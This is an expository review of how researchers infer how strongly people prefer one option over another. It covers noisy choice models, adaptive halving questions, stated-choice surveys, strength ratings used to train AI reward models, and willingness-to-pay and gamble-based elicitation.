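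Suppose the person tries all the options in turn and tracks the average payoff of each, along with a margin of error that shrinks with every try. They drop an option for good once its average is more than two margins below the best. An observer who knows this rule can calculate the margin when the person drops an option, and twice that margin is a good estimate of the gap in average payoff between that option and the best one. For example, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the person plans 100,000 choices, dropping an option after about 370 tries indicates a gap of roughly 0.5, while dropping it after about 1,470 tries indicates a gap of 0.25.

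Guo and colleagues proved that an observer's estimate can't be precise unless the person tries the inferior option many times. People abandon bad options early, so those options are the hardest to measure. In a simulation with four options, the estimates were least accurate for the option with the lowest payoff.

In their counterexample, a person picks options at random for a fixed period and then commits to whichever did best. The early choices are as noisy as possible, but they reveal nothing about the size of the gaps between payoffs, because the person would have made them the same way whatever the payoffs were. Noise is informative about the gaps only if its amount or timing depends on them.

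The observer must know which learning rule the person follows. An observer who knows the rule but not how cautious the person is can still recover the gaps up to a common scale, and so can tell that one option falls short by twice as much as another. The researchers tested their estimates on simulated payoffs, including a simulation of battery charging based on real experiments. A standard algorithm made the choices in every test, and the researchers left open how the method would work for people, who often explore at random.

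### Comparisons against demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues also studied which kind of question to ask a noisy person. In a comparison, the person chooses between two courses of action. In a demonstration, they carry out the task themselves, so they choose from everything they could have done. A demonstration can reveal more because the person rejects so many alternatives. In a simulated grid of colored tiles, demonstrations did reveal more at high βs, but at low βs the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration.

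This finding shows that noise harms comparisons less than demonstrations, not that it improves comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues explain it with a small example in which a few actions would reveal a lot about the person's goal and many mediocre ones would reveal little. A noisy demonstrator often ends up with a mediocre action, but a comparison can offer only two revealing ones. In that example the possible rewards have fixed sizes, and the learner only has to find out which set of them is right. A more consistent person then always makes the comparison more informative, as in the top row of the table above.

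### How much of this involved real people

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated people, and usually the learner knew their β or their bias in advance. Chan and colleagues say they used simulations because experimenters can't assign biases to people and have no independent record of a person's true utilities to check inferences against. Newer work often simulates noise too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) added random errors to the underlying rewards, which mostly reversed comparisons between similar options. It called for studies with people to find realistic amounts of noise.

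Ghosal and colleagues ran a small study with seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations in the grid of colored tiles. To avoid the problem of unknown utilities, they told each participant which rewards to pursue. They could then estimate β by counting mistakes against that known goal. The estimates improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. Participants were nearly perfect on comparisons, so estimating β made little difference there.

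Liu and colleagues used a larger set of human data, 42,306 comparisons derived from people's ratings of chatbot answers, and estimated βs for 14 groups of annotators on 22 topics. They then used the inferred utilities to pick the best of several answers to each question. The selected answers had an average human rating of 69.7 when their method chose both the pairs and the groups, against 68.7 when it chose both at random. That gain comes from the whole method, so the comparison does not show how much of it, if any, came from asking less consistent people.

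## The opposing case: consistent choosers reveal tradeoffs best when asked near indifference

When Liu and colleagues compared ways of allocating 1,000 questions, choosing the right pairs helped more than choosing the right teachers. A researcher who can change the options gains even more. Suppose someone always picks a concert ticket over a book. Repeating the question would reveal nothing new, but the researcher can add $5 to the book, then $50, and search for the amount at which the person switches. If they switch at $32, they value the ticket $32 more than the book. A perfectly consistent person can therefore provide cardinal information, and the more consistent the person is, the more precisely the researcher can locate the switch.

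### Ten questions about one price

Suppose a perfectly consistent person values an item between $0 and $100. The researcher first offers a choice between the item and $50. If the person takes the item, it is worth more than $50 to them, and the next offer is $75. If they take the money, the next offer is $25. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers shrink it from $100 to just under 10 cents ($100/2¹⁰), and fourteen shrink it to less than a cent.

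Halving always sets the money at the middle of the range still open, so the researcher's belief about the gap stays centered on zero. Barnett and colleagues found that high βs are best in this situation. They note that existing methods of choosing questions could easily be added to theirs.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) makes a similar argument about inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. Many sets of rewards can explain what a perfectly rational agent does in any one environment, so researchers had thought the problem was ill-posed. Amin and Singh let the experimenter redesign the environment. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between states directly. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states.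 After each choice, the experimenter adjusts the gamble's odds to halve the range in which the state's value could lie. An agent that is indifferent between a state and a 70% chance of the best one values that state at 0.7, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Each round can test many states at once, so about 21 rounds would place 100 states to within a hundredth of the scale.

Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter with less control, who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always walks to square x reveals little about square y. But if walls lengthen the route to x, the agent may switch to y. If it does so when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and each step of delay cuts a reward's worth by a fifth, then y is worth at least 21% as much as x. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze to learn from,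 even the best estimates were off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Amin and Singh accept that no experiment can reveal the zero point or the unit of the rewards. They consider this limit superficial because an agent would behave the same way whether its rewards were in dollars or cents.

### Noisy answers near the switch

Real people make mistakes, so suppose that someone who values an item at v dollars chooses between it and c dollars by the logit rule, with a gap of v − c. The Fisher information about v from one choice is β²p(1 − p), as before. If the researcher sets c equal to v, then p is ½ and the information is β²/4. After n independent choices, the standard error is

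1/√(nβ²/4) = 2/(β√n).

A hundred questions therefore give a standard error of 20 cents for a person with β = 1 and 5 cents for one with β = 4. The first person would have to answer 1,600 questions to match the second.

For a fixed pair of options, the information peaked at a finite β. Here the price matches the value, so p stays at ½ however consistent the person is, and the information keeps growing in proportion to β².

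But nobody knows the person's value, v, at the start. The next table shows how much information one choice gives when the price differs from v by various amounts.

| Price misses the value by | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 64 |
| $0.50 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| $1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.00003 |
| $2 | 0.10 | 0.005 | almost 0 |

A consistent chooser's answers reveal far more than an erratic chooser's when the price is near the point of indifference, but far less when it is $2 away. A researcher who guesses one price and repeats it a hundred times might therefore learn more from the erratic chooser.

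But consistency also helps the researcher get close to the indifference point. When the price is $5 off, a person with β = 4 gives the wrong answer about twice in a billion tries, so repeatedly halving the price range works almost perfectly until the range is narrow. A person with β = 0.1 would answer wrongly 38% of the time at the same distance, and one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half.

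Plain halving would not reveal such a mistake. The researcher never asks a question that earlier answers have already settled, so no answer can contradict another. Somebody who answered by flipping a coin would also end up with a value that looked accurate to within 10 cents. To find out whether a person is consistent, the researcher has to repeat some questions.

### Several attributes at once

The same method gives tradeoff rates. Suppose a traveler gives fixed weights to minutes, dollars and changes of train. The researcher finds that she will pay up to $3 to save ten minutes, so a minute is worth 30 cents to her. She will accept up to 12 extra minutes to avoid a change. If a minute has a weight of 1, a dollar has a weight of about 3.3 and a change has a weight of 12.

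The researcher can now compare journeys the chooser has never been asked about. A direct train that takes 40 minutes and costs $5 is worse for her, by the equivalent of 8 minutes or $2.40, than a 30-minute trip with one change that costs $2. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change any of her answers, so the researcher still can't tell how large the weights are overall. But her answers do fix the ratios between the weights, and those ratios determine how large the gap between any two journeys is relative to any other gap.

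Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove this for any number of attributes. They assume the weights are not negative and set their sum to 1, which fixes the overall scale by convention. Their algorithm searches one dimension at a time and picks each pair so that the answer rules out about half the remaining possibilities. For m attributes and an error of at most ε, the number of questions grows in proportion to m·log(√m/ε). With ten attributes, nine searches of about eight questions each would bring the weights to within 0.01 of the truth if every question halved the range exactly.

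The result may be very different if the learner can't choose the pairs. Ge and colleagues imagine a source that supplies only pairs in which one option is better on every attribute. Someone who cares only about speed and someone who cares only about price would always give the same answers, so a learner could never tell them apart. Noise would help here. If both people followed the logit rule, how often each made a mistake would depend on their weights, and Ge and colleagues point out that a structured model of noise like this makes each answer more informative. Their paper therefore supports both sides, depending on whether the learner picks the pairs.

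When the learner chooses the pairs, noise only increases the number of questions needed. Ge and colleagues deal with it by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the learner treats the indifference point as found and stops searching in that direction. The number of repetitions depends on how far the choice probability is from ½ at the required accuracy. Under the logit rule, doubling β roughly doubles that distance when the required accuracy is high, which cuts the repetitions to about a quarter. The formula for a single price depends on β in the same way.

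### Recovery without the logit rule

Neither the halving argument nor the calculation of ratios needs a formula for how people make mistakes. This is an advantage over methods that infer gaps from choice frequencies, which depend on the exact shape of the choice curve. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) also drop the assumption of fixed weights. They ask when an error-free person's choices must eventually lead a researcher to that person's true preference and no other.

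The experiment mainly requires variety. The options must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the researcher must eventually test every pair of them. The preference must also be "locally strict", which rules out thick regions of indifference: whenever one option is at least as good as another, some nearby pair has a strict winner. The researcher recovers only a ranking, but a ranking of all combinations of time and money contains the rate at which the person trades one for the other.

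Variety is not enough if the researcher allows any preference. Chambers and colleagues describe a person who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, in an experiment that never offers 0. The data always fit a strange alternative, in which utility starts high at 0, drops just above it and then climbs again. As the experiment grows, the drop can move closer to 0, staying below the smallest number offered. In the limit, the researcher would conclude that 0 is as good as anything else. To prevent this, the researcher must rule out such preferences in advance.

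In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) find a similar problem for utilities. Even when a theory allows only one utility function for each preference, estimates may not approach that function as they fit more and more choices. Payoffs in money solve the problem in the settings they study, because the researcher can assume that more money is better.

The 2019 paper also covers people who make mistakes. The researcher chooses the preference that contradicts the fewest answers, and this works in the long run as long as the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. The researcher does not need to know how likely mistakes are or what causes them. When the set of possible preferences is not too rich, the paper gives a bound on the number of choices needed. This bound is four times as large for a person who errs on a quarter of all choices as for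 one who never errs. More consistency is better here because the questions vary and the researcher does not use the error rate to measure anything.

### When nobody can adjust the options

All of this requires a comparison good that can be offered in small enough steps. Suppose the researcher can only offer whole bottles of wine, and a perfectly consistent person prefers a concert ticket to three bottles but not to four. The ticket is then worth between three and four bottles, and no further question of this kind will narrow the range. A noisy person's choices can reveal more. With β = 1 per bottle, someone who values the ticket at 3.3 bottles picks it over three bottles 57% of the time, while someone who values it at 3.7 does so 67% of the time. With enough repetition, the researcher could tell these two people apart, which would be impossible if both were perfectly consistent.

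Fixed pairs are a more extreme case, because an annotator who compares two chatbot answers usually can't be offered the worse answer plus a little extra helpfulness. Ge and colleagues note that AI developers do select the pairs they show to annotators. But the algorithm Ge and colleagues propose has to construct options with exactly the right differences in attributes, which they acknowledge is a challenge for language models. Money could be the measure instead, if annotators can say what a better answer is worth in dollars.

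Respondents must also answer truthfully, and adaptive questions can give them a reason not to. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) gives an example that works like a bet on two horses. A person thinks horse A has a 30% chance of winning and horse B a 70% chance. In the first round, they have $1 to spend on tickets that cost $1 each and pay $1 if the horse wins. The researcher then makes whichever ticket they bought twice as expensive as the other, to see if they still want it, and pays out one of the two rounds at random. Betting honestly on B in both rounds has an expected payout of about 61 cents. If the person bets on A first, B tickets cost half as much as A tickets in the second round, and switching to B then raises the expected payout to about 68 cents.

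A perfectly consistent person could follow this strategy without error, and the researcher would get a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The problem has solutions in some settings. For choices between a lottery and a sure amount, Echenique and Prasad show that if payment depends only on the final decision, the researcher can use halving and answering truthfully is still in the person's interest.

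### Respondents who never switch

Surveys of travelers reveal less about how much people value their time when the questions miss their indifference points. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, explain why using routes that differ only in time and cost. If the faster route costs 10 kroner more and saves 20 minutes, a traveler who chooses it values an hour at 30 kroner or more, and one who refuses it values an hour at 30 kroner or less. Travelers who accept some offers and refuse others therefore give researchers both a lower and an upper bound. Those who always take the cheapest route give only an upper bound, and those who always take the fastest give only a lower bound.

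In a Danish survey of 2,197 people, most of whom made eight such choices, about 16% always took the cheapest route and 6% always took the fastest. Such answers are often called lexicographic, because the person seems to decide on one attribute alone. They were especially common among consistent people, making up 474 of the 1,019 respondents whose answers never contradicted one another. For the other 545, the upper and lower bounds on the value of their time were 18 kroner an hour apart on average, around an estimated value of 37 kroner. That is a useful measurement from so few questions, though eight questions that each halved the remaining range would have narrowed it to 1/256 of its starting width.

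The remaining 54% contradicted themselves at least once, even though the questions were about as simple as such questions get. So perfectly consistent choosers are less common than the halving argument might suggest. Rouwendal and Blaeij also found many inconsistent respondents in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, and their contradictions seemed to be incidental mistakes. Among the consistent respondents, they found many lexicographic patterns.

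Some researchers drop respondents with these patterns, but this can change the results a lot. With everyone included, Hess and colleagues estimated the value of an hour at 38 kroner. Without the people who always took the cheapest route, the estimate was 56, and without those who always took the fastest, it was 28. Some of this change is expected because people who never pay for speed probably do value their time less, so removing them raises the average. Hess and colleagues warn that overly aggressive cleaning discards valid data and can bias the estimates.

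It is also hard to know why a person never switches. Their preference may be too strong for any offer in the survey to overcome, they may be bored and using a shortcut, or they may be protesting. In a South Yorkshire survey, 46 of 99 car users chose their car over a planned tram in all 12 questions, and many respondents had been disturbed by noise from the tram's construction. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) found that people who answered lexicographically on an attribute were more likely than others to say it had been decisive for them. This fits a strong preference, but a person who used the attribute as a shortcut might say the same.

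Better questions can reduce the problem. Hess and colleagues recommend a range of tradeoffs wide enough to make people switch, with steps small enough to give narrow bounds. It is hard to do both when each person answers only a few questions. Asking more questions makes a person more likely to switch at least once, but it also tires people. Very large incentives can also make the choices unrealistic.

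Brown, Dickinson and Paskewitz (2016), in *Partially observable latent class analysis (POLCA)*, analyzed a mosquito-control survey in Madison, Wisconsin, whose questions revealed tradeoffs for only some respondents. They estimated that 15% always rejected new control programs when the risk of West Nile virus was low or medium, but began to make tradeoffs when it was high. Another 46% always avoided the option of doing nothing. They suggest that these people may value control at far more than any price in a survey, in which case their choices give only a lower bound on what they would pay.

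## Asking people to rate how strongly they prefer

When no offer makes a person switch, a researcher can ask them to rate on a scale how much better the chosen option is. This strength rating takes only one question per pair. It doesn't depend on the person making mistakes, so a perfectly consistent chooser can give one as easily as anyone else, but it is hard to know what the rating measures.

### A slider beside every choice

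In 2009, Butler and colleagues had 138 participants at the University of East Anglia each make 100 choices between two lotteries. Participants moved a button from the middle of a bar towards the lottery they preferred, and moved it further if their preference was stronger. As the button moved outwards, a caption changed from "slightly better" to "better", "much better" and finally "very much better". At the end, each participant played one randomly drawn choice for real money and earned £10.25 on average.

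The payment depended on which lottery participants chose, not on how far they moved the button. Experimental economists usually distrust answers that don't affect people's pay, because people may give them carelessly. Almost all the participants used the full range of the bar, which suggests that they made some effort, but their ratings could still be inaccurate. The researchers therefore checked whether the ratings responded to improvements that everyone should agree on.

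In 20 pairs of lotteries, one lottery was plainly better than the other. The starting lottery was either a 15% chance of £15 or a 35% chance of £35. The better version raised the prize by £1 or £10, or the chance of winning by 1 or 10 percentage points. Half of the displays lined up the winning tickets of the two lotteries, which made the advantage easy to see. The others put the winning tickets at opposite ends.

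Participants saw most of these pairs twice, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. In the clear displays, 8 averaged ratings (about 1.4%) favored the worse lottery, compared with 55 (about 10%) in the harder displays. The table shows how many people gave each rating in the clear displays when the better lottery had a larger prize.

| Better lottery compared with worse | Gain in average payout | Slightly better | Better | Much better | Very much better | Favored the worse lottery |
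|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% chance of £16 instead of £15 | £0.15 | 39 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 35% chance of £36 instead of £35 | £0.35 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 15% chance of £25 instead of £15 | £1.50 | 15 | 17 | 10 | 26 | 0 |
| 35% chance of £45 instead of £35 | £3.50 | 7 | 23 | 16 | 22 | 1 |

The choices are almost identical in every row, so a researcher who saw only the choices could hardly tell a £1 improvement from a £10 one. But in the ratings, "slightly better" becomes steadily less common as the improvement grows, even though different people rated the £15 and £35 lotteries.

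The same pattern appears within individuals. Across all the clear displays, people gave the larger improvement a higher rating in 135 of 274 comparisons, the same rating in 123 and a lower one in 16. The ratings therefore contain some information about how strong a preference is, while choices contain almost none. But that information is coarse, since a tenfold difference in the improvement did not change the rating nearly half the time.

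Ratings also differed between pairs in which nearly everyone chose the same lottery, though neither lottery was plainly better. In one group, 93% preferred a lottery that paid either £25 or £12, with equal chances, to a 60% chance of £25, and 90% preferred a 50% chance of £12 to a 10% chance of £25. If people weight utilities by probability, the difference in value in both pairs is half the utility of £12 minus a tenth of the utility of £25. Yet 44 of 68 people called the safer lottery "much better" or "very much better" in the pair with the higher payouts, and only 7 of 69 did so in the other.

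Butler and colleagues count this as evidence against the standard theory of choice under risk. It might also mean that people move the button further when more money is at stake. The choices can't show which explanation is right, because they were nearly unanimous in both pairs.

### Strength or confidence

Twelve people rated a £1 improvement in a 15% chance of winning "very much better", but it is hard to believe they preferred it that strongly. Butler and colleagues suspect that some participants were reporting how sure they were of having chosen correctly. Participants pushed the button all the way to the end 1,359 times, and 883 of those ratings came from pairs in which one lottery was plainly better, though such pairs made up no more than about a quarter of the questions.

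In later studies, the researchers first gave an example explaining the difference between strength and confidence, which seemed to help when one option was plainly better. For other pairs, the two are harder to separate. Someone who finds two options nearly equal will usually report both a weak preference and little confidence, and the researchers found the two reports highly correlated.

The distinction matters because confidence depends partly on how noisy a person's judgments are. A consistent person may be as sure about a small gap as an inconsistent person is about a large one. If ratings express confidence, they may be closer to βΔ than to Δ, and would then have the same scale problem as choices.

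Ratings are also noisy. When people rated the same pair twice, the ratings differed by about 0.7 of a level on average in the clear displays and by a full level in the harder ones. Averaging ratings helps, whereas averaging 20 identical choices does not. The ratings also varied more for larger improvements, which Butler and colleagues take as a sign that the noise in people's judgments differs between pairs. Some of this difference may come from the scale, since most ratings of small improvements were at the lowest level and had little room to vary.

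Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a rating measures a value gap. Participants compared various sure amounts with each of two bets, a long shot with a 25% chance of £40 and a safer bet with a 90% chance of £10. The table shows one group's average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongest preference for the sure amount) to 8 (strongest preference for the bet).

| Sure amount | Long shot | Safer bet |
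|---|---|---|
| £8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| £4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The long shot did better against £8, and the safer bet did better against £4. If the ratings measured differences in utility, the sure amount would cancel out and the same bet would do better both times. Butler and colleagues attribute the reversal to similarity. A 90% chance of £10 resembles a sure amount, so people's ratings of it change sharply when the sure amount changes. Ratings therefore seem to depend on how easy the options are to compare, as well as on how much their values differ.

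### Ranking the gaps without measuring them

Even a rating that perfectly tracks how strongly people prefer one option may not measure how much more they value it, because nobody knows whether the step from "slightly better" to "better" equals the step from "better" to "much better". The captions also influenced the answers, since many participants stopped moving the button just after the wording changed. When the researchers tried an 11-point scale with only its ends defined, many people still used just a few of the points.

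The bar also has a maximum. About a third of participants rated a £10 improvement in a 35% chance of winning "very much better", which left them no higher rating for an improvement of £1,000. Butler and colleagues consider a bounded scale adequate for the payoffs in most experiments. For larger differences, ratings would reach a ceiling, as choice frequencies do at smaller ones.

*Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) avoids these problems by ranking the strengths of preferences instead of measuring them. A parent may be able to say "I prefer School A to School B more than I prefer School C to School D" without knowing how many times more. The model assigns a number to each pair of options, with higher numbers for stronger preferences. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 would describe three increasingly strong preferences as well as 1, 10 and 500 would.

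The model's main restriction is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. If strength of preference were a difference in utility, the gap between A and C would have to equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Gerasimou thinks this second requirement is too demanding, because it implies that people perceive their preferences as precisely as a thermometer measures temperature.

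A ranking of gaps gives more information than a ranking of options but less than cardinal utilities. Suppose a commuter prefers the bus to walking more than they prefer the train to the bus. If gaps in utility add up, this rules out utilities of 10 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0 for walking, but it fits both 10, 9 and 0 and 10, 6 and 0. If the train runs 80% of the time and the commuter otherwise has to walk, going to the station has an expected utility of 8. A commuter who values the bus at 9 should therefore take it, while one who values it at 6 should try the train, even though both rank the gaps the same way.

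Gerasimou gives a condition for checking whether a person's choices fit the model when those choices are recorded with ratings, response times or willingness to pay. Some ratings may fail even this weaker test. If one person's ratings of the two bets reversed as the group averages did, those ratings would break the model's main restriction, whichever bet the person preferred.

Comparing the strength of preferences between people requires a further assumption. Butler and colleagues assume only that each participant uses the bar consistently, not that "much better" means the same to everyone. Gerasimou puts everyone's strengths on the same set of whole numbers, which makes them comparable if we give each person equal weight. Equal weighting is a decision about how to treat people, and it does not show whether one person really cares more than another.

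### Graded labels in AI training

AI developers collect strength ratings on a large scale and combine ratings from many people. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by over 6,400 annotators. At least three annotators judged each pair, and each rated their preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better. The dataset records these ratings as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign if the annotator preferred the answer shown first.

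Annotators who agree on which answer is better can still disagree about how much better it is. NVIDIA's public description of the *HelpSteer 3* dataset includes two attempts at a small programming task. One annotator called the first attempt slightly better, another better, and a third much better. The overall label is the average, "better".

Groups of annotators also differ. Annotators from the company Scale AI labeled general, science and coding questions, and most often chose "better" in one direction or the other. Annotators from another company, Translated, labeled questions in languages other than English, and their labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently. They also note that the multilingual questions may have been easier, making the answers closer in quality. We can't tell from the labels alone which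 explanation is right.

To use these ratings, developers usually change how they fit the logit rule. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common methods, whose numbers are in the table. The last column shows the gap that each target probability implies under the logit rule with β = 1.

| Rating | Margin | Weight | Target probability | Gap implied by the target |
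|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | not used | 0.65 | 0.6 |

One method subtracts a margin from the difference between the two answers' scores before the logit rule converts the result into a probability, so training pushes the scores further apart when the rating is stronger. Another weights the labels, so that one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. Neither method limits the gap for a single pair, because a larger gap always fits better, just as it does after 20 identical choices. A third method sets a target probability, which gives a finite gap by treating the rating as a choice frequency that nobody observed. In all three methods, the developers choose the numbers, which Afsharrad and colleagues call ad hoc.

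The evidence that these methods improve reward models is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that weighting raised a reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. Kaufmann and colleagues used preferences that annotators had marked as slight or clear. They compared each annotator's ratings only with each other, which avoids the problem of personal scales, but gained just 0.6 points on RewardBench, which could easily be chance. They think noise in the ratings is one likely reason the gain was so small. RewardBench checks only the direction of a preference, so even a clear gain would not show that a model had learned how strong preferences are.

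Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning what the labels mean from the data. In their model, an annotator perceives the gap between two options with some random error and picks the label whose range contains the perceived gap. Training estimates the boundaries between these ranges along with the options' scores, so "better" can cover a wider range than "slightly better".

On 448 comparisons it had not seen, rated on seven levels from much worse to much better, the model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained by the three older methods, with boundaries between levels fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Ratings therefore contain information about preference strength that a model can learn, though it still gets the exact level wrong more often than not.

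The new method still has the scale problem. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training example in the correct range, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 always improves the fit. They penalize large boundaries to stop this, so the overall size of the scores depends partly on the penalty.

### Whether stronger ratings predict agreement

One way to check a rating is to see whether it predicts another person's preference. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tried this with HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They set aside one annotator's vote on a pair of answers and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same answer. They then averaged the strength of the remaining ratings and checked whether the excluded annotator had also preferred that answer.

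| Average strength of the other ratings | Votes set aside | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher for the strongest ratings than for the weakest. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels carry relevant information but warn that the result doesn't show that the levels are equally spaced. Their training method still uses equally spaced margins by default. With those margins and no other changes, their larger model beat one trained on direction alone in 54.8% of 800 comparisons judged by another reward model, and their smaller model did so in 50.6%.

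The audit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had already filtered the data. For each pair, they kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2. Annotators could not answer 0, so a pair with a dissenting vote of −1 could stay in the data only if the other two votes were both 1. The filter had therefore removed every pair with a dissenting vote in which the other two ratings averaged more than 1. This explains both figures of 100%, and the difference of 3.65 points would have appeared even if strong ratings predicted nothing.

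A fairer test would use all the votes, including those filtered out. It would still not show whether people agree more about strongly rated pairs because the options differ more in value or because judgments of those pairs are less noisy.

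## Measuring strength by payments and gambles

Nobody knows whether "much better" is twice as strong as "better" or ten times as strong, but $10 is always five times $2. Economists therefore often measure strength of preference by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give to get one option rather than another. At that price, the person is indifferent between buying the better option and keeping the money along with the worse one. If u is utility, w is the price and λ is the utility of a dollar, then

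u(better) − λw = u(worse),

so the value gap Δ equals λw. Someone who would pay $10 for one improvement and $2 for another has a gap five times as large for the first, whatever λ is. The consistency parameter β doesn't appear in the equation, so the method works as well for a perfectly consistent chooser as for anyone else.

Measuring strength by payments assumes that λ stays the same, so that the last dollar a person spends is worth as much to them as the first. Economists call this quasi-linear utility. The assumption is reasonable when the payment is a few dollars, but poor when it is a year's income.

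### Making the truth the best answer

People may have reasons to misstate what they would pay for something. A shopper who expects to pay whatever they say will say too little, and one who expects to pay nothing can exaggerate without losing money. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a procedure that removes both reasons, because the stated price determines whether the person buys but not how much they pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes the procedure. The person states a price, and the experimenter then draws another price at random. If the stated price is at least as high as the drawn one, the person must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise they can't buy.

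Suppose a buyer values a lamp at $6, and the drawn price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10. If she states $8 and the draw is $7, she pays $7 for a lamp she values at $6. If she states $4 and the draw is $5, she misses a chance to buy the lamp for $1 less than it is worth to her. If she states $6, she buys whenever the price is below $6 and never when it is above.

| Stated price | Buyer's average gain |
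|---|---|
| $3 | $1.35 |
| $4 | $1.60 |
| $5 | $1.75 |
| $6 | $1.80 |
| $7 | $1.75 |
| $8 | $1.60 |
| $10 | $1.00 |

A buyer does best by stating her true price, but she loses only 5 cents on average if she misses it by a dollar. The procedure therefore gives her little reason to work out her price to the nearest dollar.

People also misunderstand the rules. Cason and Plott concluded that many people may mistake the procedure for an auction in which they pay the price they state. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated their results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. A buyer who made this mistake would do best to state $3 for the $6 lamp, because she would expect a 30% chance of buying it at a gain of $3.

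The range of random prices seems to affect the prices people state, though it shouldn't matter to someone who understands the procedure. In a version for sellers, owners of the item state the lowest price they would accept. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the upper limit of the range tends to influence this price. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing evidence that buyers' prices also depend on how the experimenter draws the random price.

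A price list makes the rules easier to understand. In each row, the buyer says whether they would buy the lamp at a given price, from $1 up to $10 in steps of $1. The experimenter then picks one row at random and carries out that answer. A buyer who says yes up to $6 and no from $7 values the lamp at between $6 and $7. The list is less precise than a stated price, but it shows whether buyers contradict themselves, for example by refusing at $5 and accepting at $8. It also avoids the problem that Echenique and Prasad found with adaptive questions, because the rows are fixed in advance and no answer can improve a later offer.

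Large surveys often ask each person about a single price instead. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) note that economists think this format elicits truthful answers under certain conditions, including that the survey has real consequences. But one yes or no gives little information about how much a person values the option, so the resulting estimates can be imprecise and unreliable.

Prices also depend on whether people are asked to buy or sell. Rotteveel et al. cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which people wanted about 3.3 times as much money to give something up as they would pay to get it. Confusion about the rules could produce such a difference, but *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary*, which used a price list to identify who had understood them, concludes that the difference can occur without confusion. Researchers comparing value gaps should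 therefore ask only for buying prices or only for selling prices.

### Indifference between a sure thing and a gamble

Gambles can measure a value gap without money. Take the two commuters again, who can rely on the bus but have to walk if the train is cancelled. The researcher varies q, the probability that the train runs, until the commuter is indifferent between the bus and going to the station. This value of q is the probability equivalent of the bus. If the commuter weights utilities by probability, then

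u(bus) = q·u(train) + (1 − q)·u(walking),

and rearranging gives

(u(train) − u(bus)) / (u(train) − u(walking)) = 1 − q.

Both commuters may choose with perfect consistency, but the one with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 is indifferent at q = 0.9, so the gap between train and bus is a tenth of the gap between train and walking. The commuter with utilities of 10, 1 and 0 is indifferent at q = 0.1, so the first gap is nine tenths of the second.

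The random draw works here as well. The commuter states the lowest chance of a train they would accept instead of the bus, and the experimenter draws a chance at random. If the drawn chance is at least as high as the stated one, the commuter gets the gamble at the drawn chance. Otherwise they get the bus. Suppose the first commuter understates and says 0.7. A draw of 0.8 then gives them a gamble worth 8 instead of a bus worth 9. If they overstate and say 0.95, a draw of 0.93 leaves them on the bus when they could have had a gamble worth 9.3.

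A gamble can also compare improvements to two unrelated things. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed fix for a spelling error in one chatbot answer and a 1% chance of fixing a medical error in another. The spelling fix is then worth 1% as much to them as the medical one. But if the true figure were one in a million, few people could give a meaningful answer, so the researcher would have to work through improvements of intermediate size.

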